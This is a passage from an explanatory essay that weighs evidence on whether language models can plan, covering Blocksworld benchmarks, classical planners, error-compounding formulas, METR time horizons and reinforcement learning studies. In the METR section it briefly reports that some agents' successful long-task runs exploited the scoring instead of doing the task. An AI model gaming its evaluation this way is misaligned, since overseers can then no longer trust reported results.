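Mystery Blocksworld is a disguised version that replaces the usual names with misleading words, such as "attack" for picking up a block. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested ordinary language models and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, on both versions. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) added DeepSeek R1. The table shows how many of the 600 problems each model solved without seeing an example first.

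| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-mini | 340 | 115 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 582 | 256 |

The results from the first four models support Kambhampati's explanation. Llama solved 63% of the plain problems but fewer than 1% of the same problems in disguise. Valmeekam and colleagues also told the models how to translate the new names back into the old ones. Language models are usually good at translation, yet GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems.

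The reasoning models did much better on the disguised problems, though worse than on the plain ones. Because the misleading words might have appeared in o1's training data, Valmeekam and colleagues also replaced every name with a random string. o1-preview solved 37% of these problems, while earlier models solved none. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that in a different planning domain, o1-preview solved 94% of plain problems and 52% of disguised ones.

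o1-preview did badly on longer problems. It solved only 24% of 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, and most of its successes needed fewer than 28. When the goal was impossible, it recognised this in 27% of cases and gave a complete but useless plan in 54%. It also cost $42 per 100 problems and took about 40 seconds for each, while a classical planner solved every problem in the main set, at about a quarter of a second each and almost no cost.

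### Frontier models against classical planners

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp set a much harder test, which they later extended to models from 2026. They wrote 360 new problems in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a program checked every plan. For comparison, the researchers ran three classical planners, two of which had won events at that competition, for up to 30 minutes per problem. The table shows the number of problems solved with meaningful names and with random strings.

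| System | Meaningful names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

With meaningful names, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three planners. When the names were replaced with random strings, it solved only 6% fewer problems, while R1 solved 41% fewer. By Kambhampati's own test, the best model barely depended on familiar words.

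A model might still recognise a familiar problem by its structure. When Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's chain of thought, they found that it often identified four of the eight domains despite the random names. For instance, it recognised a puzzle about pushing things around a grid as the game Sokoban. With the random names, its score fell by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the four it never identified. If recognition explained its success, it should have done much worse in the domains it didn't identify.

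In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up, as in the six-step plan above. This strategy is well known, so in a sense the model did retrieve it, but it still had to apply it to a new arrangement of blocks, and it produced a valid plan. The strategy doesn't always give the shortest plan, and Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners are still much better when the plan must be the shortest possible. Classical planners also use much less computing power, typically solving a problem within seconds on one processor core.

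The results varied by domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 problems in one domain with repetitive plans, compared with 30 for Scorpion Maidu. Gemini solved only 16 of 45 in Rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31.

Other tests have been harder for reasoning models. *LexiCon* (2025) adds restrictions on the order in which things may happen. With ten restrictions, most of the five models tested, which included R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, found no valid plan for most problems. R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had also solved fewer than half of Corrêa and colleagues' problems, so stronger models may not fail in the same way. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel et al., 2026) asks models about separate parts of planning, such as which actions are possible in a given situation. With a few exceptions, the models scored below 65%. A model may thus find a working plan without being able to answer every question about its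 actions.

### Apple's puzzle study

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published "The Illusion of Thinking", which tested reasoning models on puzzles that could be made steadily larger. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero, which the paper called "complete accuracy collapse". In "A Knockout Blow for LLMs", published in *Communications of the ACM*, Gary Marcus connected the result with Kambhampati's arguments and with his own view, dating back to a 1999 experiment, that neural networks extrapolate poorly.

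The size of a puzzle can be a poor measure of its difficulty, though. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023 moves and fifteen need 32,767. A model that can apply the method can still reach its output limit before it lists every move.

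In another puzzle, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, and no one can be left with someone else's partner unless their own is there. Critics pointed out that some of Apple's versions had no solution, because six or more pairs can't cross in a boat that holds three. The Decoder reported that when a Spanish team repeated the tests, the models struggled most with five-pair puzzles, which have only a few solutions, and often did better on much larger ones. The team rejected Apple's main conclusion but still found that the models had a limited ability to plan long-term.

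Tools helped too. The Decoder's *Researchers push back on Apple study* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, when it could run code, noticed a mistake in its first attempt and found a way to get 20 pairs across in 39 moves. That doesn't show what the model could have done without code, but the models Corrêa and colleagues tested had no tools, and several of their valid plans were more than 200 steps long. One of GPT-5's plans had 1,729 steps, more than a ten-disc Tower of Hanoi requires.

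Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were "wrong" and came from a quirk of training that OpenAI's models have not had since GPT-5.5. He has an interest in saying so, but he also suggested that someone rerun the tests. Kambhampati thinks Apple had found the limit on how many steps the models' training had prepared them to follow, and that this limit appears to be higher in newer models.

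### Are reasoning models a different kind of system?

After o1's success on PlanBench, Valmeekam and colleagues described it as "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs". If they are right, a reasoning model that plans doesn't contradict the claim that language models can't plan. But that holds only if the claim made an exception for reasoning models before one succeeded.

The original paper only hints at an exception for reasoning models. Its claim covers autoregressive language models in general, and o1 is autoregressive. A footnote adds that chain-of-thought prompts, or training on step-by-step data, amount to "changing the nature of the original prompt/training". That could exclude reasoning models, but the footnote doesn't say whether a model trained this way could plan. The paper also counts the failure of chain-of-thought prompting as evidence for its claim, so it doesn't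 treat written steps as outside the claim's scope.

Valmeekam and colleagues also considered o1 different because they suspected that it did some kind of search before answering, though OpenAI had not explained how it worked. DeepSeek R1 showed that search wasn't necessary. It solved 582 plain Blocksworld problems, compared with 587 for o1-preview, and Kambhampati and his co-authors wrote in 2025 that it generates every token just as a standard language model does. It differs only in its training. R1 also takes roughly constant time per token, so constant time per token can't be what stops a model from planning.

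Kambhampati now says of reasoning models that "there is no extra magic". He still thinks they work mainly by approximate retrieval, and that training gradually improves their guesses using an outside checker's verdicts. He may be right about how they work. His lab found that replacing the correct reasoning in a model's chain of thought with irrelevant text didn't reduce its accuracy on a formal task, which suggests that the written steps may not mean what they appear to mean. But in 2024 retrieval was supposed to explain why models fail when the names change. If retrieval can also produce valid plans for new problems with random names, it is no longer a reason to expect failure.

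Kambhampati's claim is most fairly judged as overturned only for models with further training. His footnote gives some support for treating those models separately, and no ordinary language model in these studies did well on disguised problems. LeCun's claim covers both kinds of model, and it was wrong for planning problems like these, because reasoning models solved them while remaining autoregressive.

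## Two formal arguments: compounding errors and training on correct prefixes

One of the valid plans that GPT-5 wrote for Corrêa and colleagues had 1,729 steps, and a mistake in any of them could have ruined it. LeCun has long used simple algebra to argue that autoregressive models should almost never get outputs this long right. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that he misses a deeper problem, which is that training on correct text can keep a model from learning to plan in the first place.

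### LeCun's formula

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun argued that every new token has some probability of taking a model "out of the set of reasonable answers". He repeated the argument at New York University in September 2025. According to the trade publication PPC Land, his slide gave the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as (1 − e)^n, where e is the chance of an error at each token. The slide also included the line "It's not fixable (without a major redesign)" and the caveat he had given Fridman, that the formula assumes independent errors.

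An answer has a 50% chance of being correct when it is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) tokens long, where e is the chance of an error at each token. That length is 69 tokens if e is 1% and 693 tokens, or roughly a page of text, if e is 0.1%.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step looks like a tiny improvement on a single-step test, but it makes the half-life ten times as long. The decay is therefore unfixable only in the sense that no error rate e above zero allows correct answers of unlimited length, and the formula puts no limit on how far e can fall.

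Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error rate is the same at every token, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from an error.

The assumption of a constant error rate matters least. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that most of the risk comes from a few key tokens, on which the rest of the text depends. If 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a 1% chance of being wrong and the others are almost always right, the whole answer is correct about 60% of the time. A constant error rate of 0.05% per token, which is the same average, gives almost the same result. Concentrating the errors in key tokens slows the decay only if those tokens make up a smaller share of the text as it gets longer.

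The assumption that errors are independent matters more. Suppose a model misunderstands one question in a hundred and then gets every token of that answer wrong. Its average error rate is 1% per token, but 99% of its answers are correct, however long they are. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) rejects the assumption because a transformer processes every token with the same attention weights, so its errors are likely to be related.

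Whether a model can recover from an error matters most. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), which analyses how quality declines with length, explicitly assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption is reasonable if an answer has to match a reference token by token, but wrong for a chain of thought, where only the final answer has to be right.

### Adding a chance of recovery

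Miranda proposes a rival model with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a model that is on track goes off with probability e, and a model that is off track gets back on with probability r. If p_n is the chance of being on track after n steps, then

p_(n+1) = (1 − e)p_n + r(1 − p_n)

The first term is the chance of staying on track and the second is the chance of returning to it. The two sides balance when p is r/(e + r). The model starts on track, so it begins e/(e + r) above that level, and each step multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − e − r. This gives

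p_n = r/(e + r) + (e/(e + r))(1 − e − r)^n

With r at zero, this is LeCun's formula again. The table shows the chance of being on track when e is 0.01.

| Steps | No recovery | r = 0.001 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 37% | 39% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 9% | 95% |

A model that fixes a fifth of its outstanding mistakes at each step levels off at 95%, while one that rarely corrects them still does badly. In every column, a run of 1,000 steps almost certainly contains an error, but the columns differ in how likely an error is to remain at the end.

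Some errors can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If one error in a hundred is fatal and the model recovers from the rest, the probability of success still declines exponentially, as in LeCun's argument, but only fatal errors contribute to the decline. The half-life is then roughly 7,000 steps instead of 69.

A program that checks each step can raise r greatly, because it shows the model where the mistake is. Miranda gives the example of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proposes fitting both formulas to results from systems with such a checker to see which fits better.

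### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues measured how errors build up in a task that requires no planning. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one of the words, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

Without written reasoning, nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model with 99% accuracy on every turn would have taken 69 turns to make a mistake in half its runs, so accuracy must have fallen as the task went on.

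To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with their own and varied how many were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models did well after a long history of correct answers but were still more likely to make mistakes after wrong ones. Next-token prediction may explain this, because a transcript full of bad sums is likely to continue with another bad sum. Errors are therefore not independent, and in this case the dependence makes long tasks harder than LeCun's formula implies.

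The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue a pattern, or removing their earlier reasoning from the conversation may have helped. This result doesn't show that the models recovered from errors, because Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

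They also gave models many words at once and found the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably handle more than six. If GPT-5 never corrected a mistake, its score implies about one error in 10,000 additions and a half-life of about 6,800 additions. A sum is an easy kind of long task, though, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in separate groups.

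Results were similar for newer models in Mohsenvand's arithmetic test. GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 out of 20 sums of 1,000 digits right. Without corrections, that would require an error rate of about one digit in 20,000. We can't tell from these scores whether the models rarely make mistakes or often fix them, but either way, a formula with e at 1% and no recovery doesn't describe them.

### METR's time horizons

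Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measure a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The models work as agents with tools, so they can run their code, see when it fails and try again.

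In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a version of LeCun's formula fitted the early results well. In this version, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that the task would take a person, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent should then succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, since ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is about 0.32.

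Ord abandoned the constant failure rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis that fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. In this model, the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is less than 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was about 0.37.

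*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggests another explanation, in which a longer task is like a stronger opponent in chess ratings rather than a longer chain of steps. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t). The table compares the 80% horizons each explanation implies with METR's estimates. The estimates for GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and those for the best public models of early 2026 come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

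| | GPT-5 | Best public models, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | 2 h 17 min | about 12 h |
| 80% horizon, constant failure rate | 44 min | 3 h 52 min |
| 80% horizon, task as opponent | 34 min | 3 h |
| 80% horizon, falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | 21 min | 1 h 49 min |
| METR's 80% horizon | 25 min | about 1 h 30 min |

The constant rate overestimates how often agents succeed on short tasks and underestimates how often they succeed on long ones. For a task ten times as long as the 50% horizon, it gives a success rate of 0.1%, compared with about 6% if k is 0.6. The evidence is weaker for the newer models, because their 50% horizon could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 61 hours.

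A falling failure rate might mean that agents recover from mistakes, but a mixture of easy and impossible tasks would have a similar effect. If an agent always succeeded on half of the tasks at each length and always failed on the other half, its success rate would be 50% at every length without any recovery. METR's data show some of this mixture. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third. METR normally runs each task six times, and an agent with an even chance on every run would succeed all six times on only 1.6% of tasks. So GPT-5's success depended heavily on the particular task, not just on how many chances it had to make a mistake.

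Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks taking two minutes. If the failure rate were constant, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a ten-minute task would complete 87% of the two-minute tasks but only 12.5% of the 30-minute ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length.

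Agents can now do much longer tasks. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025, and by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, five times as long. That estimate is rough because, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the model had nearly exhausted METR's tasks. The rate of growth is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3.

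### Where length still hurts

Much useful work requires more than 80% reliability, and agents may reach 99% only on very short tasks. With k at 0.6, an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have a 99% horizon of less than a minute. If its failure rate were constant, the 99% horizon would be about ten minutes. Ord calls these horizons "deeply uncertain" because two curves that fit METR's data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 at 99% reliability.

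METR's results for long tasks may also be too high. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed successful runs on tasks of more than eight hours, it judged at least 16% illegitimate because the agents had exploited the scoring instead of doing the task. Work inside companies is messier than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured on its own work and 41 times as long as those Google had measured on its own.

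But length alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the resulting tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model could complete every step of such a task correctly and still choose a test that nobody needs.

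LeCun's algebra is valid under its assumptions, but his conclusion that autoregressive models need a major redesign to write long correct answers was wrong. Autoregressive models have since added 1,000-digit numbers and written plans with more than a thousand steps.

### The path-star graph

LeCun's formula assumes that a model predicts each token well when the preceding tokens are correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that if this is true, a program that checks each step and backtracks could correct occasional errors in a plan. They are more worried that a model trained by teacher forcing might never learn to predict the right token, which no such program could fix.

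They tested this with a puzzle called a path-star graph, in which several paths lead out from one starting point. Here is a small example with three paths:

- 7 → 12 → 40 → 3
- 7 → 25 → 8 → 31
- 7 → 66 → 19 → 54

The model's input lists the nine links in random order, followed by the start (7) and a goal (say, 31). The model has to write out the path between them: 7, 25, 8, 31. This is easy to solve backwards, because only 8 leads to 31 and only 25 leads to 8. But the model has to write 25 before 8, so it needs to trace the path before it starts writing.

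Teacher forcing puts most of the answer in the model's input. When the model learns to predict 8, its input already includes 25, so it only has to find the link that starts with 25. It can find 31 the same way. Only the choice of 25 requires planning. A model that looks up the later numbers and guesses the first one has a total loss of ln 3, or 1.10, on the path. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious cues.

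Once a model has learned the shortcut, only training on the first choice can still lead it to learn to trace the path. Learning part of the method doesn't help, because a trace that goes wrong at any step ends up at an arbitrary number. The same obstacle kept models from learning parity. The Conditioned Majority task also required models to prepare for later tokens, but partial solutions to it did much better than chance, which may be why ordinary training succeeded.

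Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large, which had been pretrained on ordinary text, got the whole path right. Path lengths include the start node.

| Graph | Ordinary training | Predicting the whole path at once | Writing the path backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 numbers | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
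| 2 paths of 20 numbers | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 numbers | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 5 numbers | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 paths of 5 numbers | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With ordinary training, accuracy was close to one divided by the number of paths, the same as picking a path at random. Mamba, which is not a transformer, did no better.

Two further tests support their explanation. When they gave the trained models a randomly chosen first step, the models almost always followed that path to its end, even if it didn't lead to the goal. And when they trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step, it still did no better than guessing. The shortcut therefore left the model with a problem that was too hard to learn from the first step alone, rather than diverting it from a solution it would otherwise have found.

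Compounding errors contributed almost nothing to this failure. When the researchers supplied the correct first step, a small transformer nearly always completed the path, even one 40 numbers long.

### Remedies

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to predict the whole path at once by replacing the answer in the input with a row of identical dummy tokens. With no answer to look up, the model had to work out every number from the graph. It learned the numbers nearest the goal first and worked backwards, although the training did not specify this order. But the method often failed, because the task is much harder without the shortcut. A small transformer trained from scratch solved only the simplest graph, and Mamba solved none.

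Reversing the answer worked much more reliably. The model then starts at the goal, and each number has only one possible predecessor, so it never has to look ahead. It still learns by next-token prediction with teacher forcing, so the objective can teach this task if the text puts the steps in a helpful order. This agrees with Malach's theorem and with the experiments on writing sums backwards. Bachmann and Nagarajan also tried predicting all the digits of three-digit sums at once. The model needed fewer examples than with ordinary training, but more than with reversed digits.

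Later researchers have looked for remedies that don't require rearranging the text. One is multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens from each position. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that this solved graphs with two paths where ordinary training failed. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) found that it was not enough for harder graphs. Only a new method reached perfect accuracy on a graph with five paths of length five. It trains a model to predict the order in which upcoming tokens will appear, rather than exactly which token comes at each position.

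*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained models to predict their own next internal state as well as the next token. These models solved close to 100% of the graphs in every layout tested. The same paper found that several methods that predict extra tokens made models worse at predicting the next one, so improving a model's planning this way may worsen its writing.

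Another approach is to use discrete diffusion models, which can fill in the answer in any order. They start from blank or scrambled text and improve it over several rounds. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) finds that they benefit from the same asymmetry as reversed training, since the path is easy to trace from the goal. To separate this benefit from other abilities, the paper includes a version of the task in which a model outputs only the first choice, so it can't use the later numbers as rough work.

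Bachmann has since worked on a method that keeps the usual left-to-right order. In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) have the model run several steps ahead internally before it outputs certain tokens, and train those steps to match the text that follows. The method did substantially better than ordinary training on mazes, Sudoku and a test of logical reasoning.

A reasoning model may not need any of these methods for a puzzle like this, because it can trace the path back from the goal in its chain of thought and then write it out in forward order. Bachmann and Nagarajan also suggest training on written steps, but they doubt this would be possible for more open-ended tasks such as writing a story.

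### How far the failure extends

Bachmann and Nagarajan said they had no formal proof of their overall argument and had not shown the failure in very large models, such as Llama 2. They accepted that a model might solve the puzzle if its earlier training had included path-finding with written steps, and said it was unclear whether the failure affected ordinary text. The later studies don't settle these questions, since they also used small models, such as one with 16 million parameters.

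Bachmann and Nagarajan conjectured that a model trained only on raw stories, however many, would write arbitrary twists and then improvise explanations for them. Suppose Bob betrays his friend Alex, and later turns out to have been a double agent who failed on purpose. The story's author must have planned the revelation before writing the betrayal. But a model that learns from the finished story sees the betrayal first, so it can predict much of the revelation from what has already happened, without having planned it.

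The experiments on rhyme make this less likely, at least over short distances, although Claude 3.5 Haiku had received further training and so isn't a clean test. Stories and poems also usually contain hints about what is coming, which should help a model learn. A model that can only partly predict where a story is going can already predict the next sentence slightly better, whereas tracing only part of a path in a path-star graph doesn't improve prediction.

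Ordinary teacher forcing did fail to teach these models a simple task, even with plenty of examples and a network able to learn it. But this doesn't support LeCun's broader claim that autoregressive models can't plan, because the same models solved the task when trained to write the path backwards, still one token at a time.

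## Whether later training and tools did the work

The models that solved disguised planning problems and found new algorithms had gone through reinforcement learning after they learned to predict text. Other successes depended on running code. Someone defending the original claims can therefore reply that these results aren't evidence about next-token prediction itself. Researchers have compared models before and after the later training to assess that reply.

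### Sample, check, reinforce

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses problems that a program can mark, such as a maths question with a known result or a coding task with tests. Training repeats three steps:

1. Sample: the model writes several solutions to the same problem, say eight.
2. Check: a program gives each solution a score of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Reinforce: training adjusts the model's weights to make the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

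In a common version called GRPO, the strength of each adjustment is the solution's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of the eight solutions are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every adjustment is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model therefore learns nothing from the problems it most needs to learn from.

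DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company built R1 by first training on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, then alternating between reinforcement learning and further training on written answers.

### What pass@k measures

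A model that fails a problem once might solve it on another try. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is right. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 2%, pass@1 is also 2%, but pass@50 is 64% and pass@256 is 99%.

Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises its success rate on A to 90% but lowers its rate on B to zero. The trained model is much more useful, since average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but it can solve fewer problems, so average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

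In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on 2,000 competition maths problems and tested it on those problems and 821 new ones.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
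|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American maths competition at least once. A version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others.

With so many tries, a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems. They found sound reasoning for most of those problems, but they were not always strict enough. One solution they print as correct adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 to get 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel out and give the right answer, 73. The results for code showed the same pattern and are less open to this objection, because a program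 is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. However, the starting model for code had already been trained to follow instructions.

Base models often do better than one right answer in 256 tries, which partly answers the bigger objection that such a rate is not much of an ability, since someone still has to pick out the right answer. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school maths problems that a small model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model failed them all when it always chose its most likely token. When it sampled instead, it was right 23.5% of the time on average and solved each problem within 64 tries.

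*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) tested a method that needs no checker and no further training. The method uses extra computation to make a base model favour whole answers to which it already gives a high probability. Single answers produced this way were about as accurate as those of a model trained by reinforcement learning, and sometimes more accurate.

In these cases, next-token prediction had already taught the model how to solve the problems, and reinforcement learning mainly made it do so reliably. Similarly, in the parity experiments of Tsilivis and colleagues, the model had learned the right method but used it only a quarter of the time.

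Newer base models can do more. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that two of them, from the Qwen and Nemotron families, can solve difficult problems without being shown examples, though successes may be rare. But a recent base model may have had extra training that GPT-3 did not get. Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, which often still uses next-token prediction but on selected text, such as instructions and worked solutions.

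### Gains beyond the starting model

Other experiments show that reinforcement learning can give a model abilities it lacked at the start. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, turned a puzzle game called Manufactoria into a new programming language, so no model could have already seen programs in it. In one family of puzzles, the program had to recognise tapes containing a given pattern of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and never succeeded, so its average success rate was probably below one in 4,000.

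Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because every attempt scored zero. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. After about 100 steps, fewer than 1% of programs passed every test, but that was enough for the researchers to go back to rewarding only complete solutions. The model barely improved for about another 450 steps, then its success rate quickly rose to nearly 100%. Sampling the starting model more often would hardly have achieved this. But that model had already had some further training, so the experiment doesn't isolate what a base model contributes.

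Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by generating their own text and training small models on it from scratch. The base models learned from arithmetic word problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on new problems of that length. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base models sometimes solved, raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. A solution counted only if every step was right, so lucky guesses can't explain the gain.

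Zhang and colleagues also varied how often the base model saw a second kind of story, such as one about schools instead of zoos. When these stories made up 0.1% or less of the training text, reinforcement learning could not extend the model's skills to them. At 1% it could, even though the ones in the training text needed only two operations. This helps explain why Yue and colleagues found no new abilities. Base models have already seen a lot of ordinary maths and code, so repeated sampling reveals most of what they can learn there. Reinforcement learning adds more when problems are slightly too hard for the model but not far beyond it.

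Cai and colleagues expanded what models could solve by combining reinforcement learning with a teacher's solutions. In each of three rounds, they found problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 tries, trained it on the teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then used reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 across five models rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The teacher's solutions probably account for much of the difference, although they also chose the training problems more carefully.

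Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model could solve more problems after training on solutions written by DeepSeek R1. Such training usually consists of predicting the next token of the solutions. The smaller model therefore needed suitable text rather than a different objective, although R1 had needed reinforcement learning to produce solutions useful for training.

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) studied which methods a model uses. They taught a small model to do arithmetic with shuffled names for the numbers, working either forwards through the steps or backwards from the result. Each method suited one of two types of problem. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, models that knew one method levelled off at 50% to 60%, while models that knew both reached at least 95%. The latter had learned from reinforcement learning when to use each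 method and had become better at carrying it out, but no new method appeared.

Whether models learn to combine skills depends on the training problems. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on separate maths skills improved each one but often didn't help with problems that needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks worked better and improved the separate skills too. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), Park, Kaur and Arora used a game in which players combine numbers to reach a target, for example making 20 from (3 + 7) × 2. Their models learned to solve problems with more numbers than those in training and to build expressions with new structures.

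Inventing a new approach was much harder. OMEGA's models still scored near zero on most problems that required one, and Sun and colleagues' models also did badly when a test called for an unfamiliar kind of solution. But these experiments used small models and little training compared with what leading companies use, so we can't infer from them how much reinforcement learning contributed to the integer multiplication method that OpenAI published in October 2026.

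### What tools add

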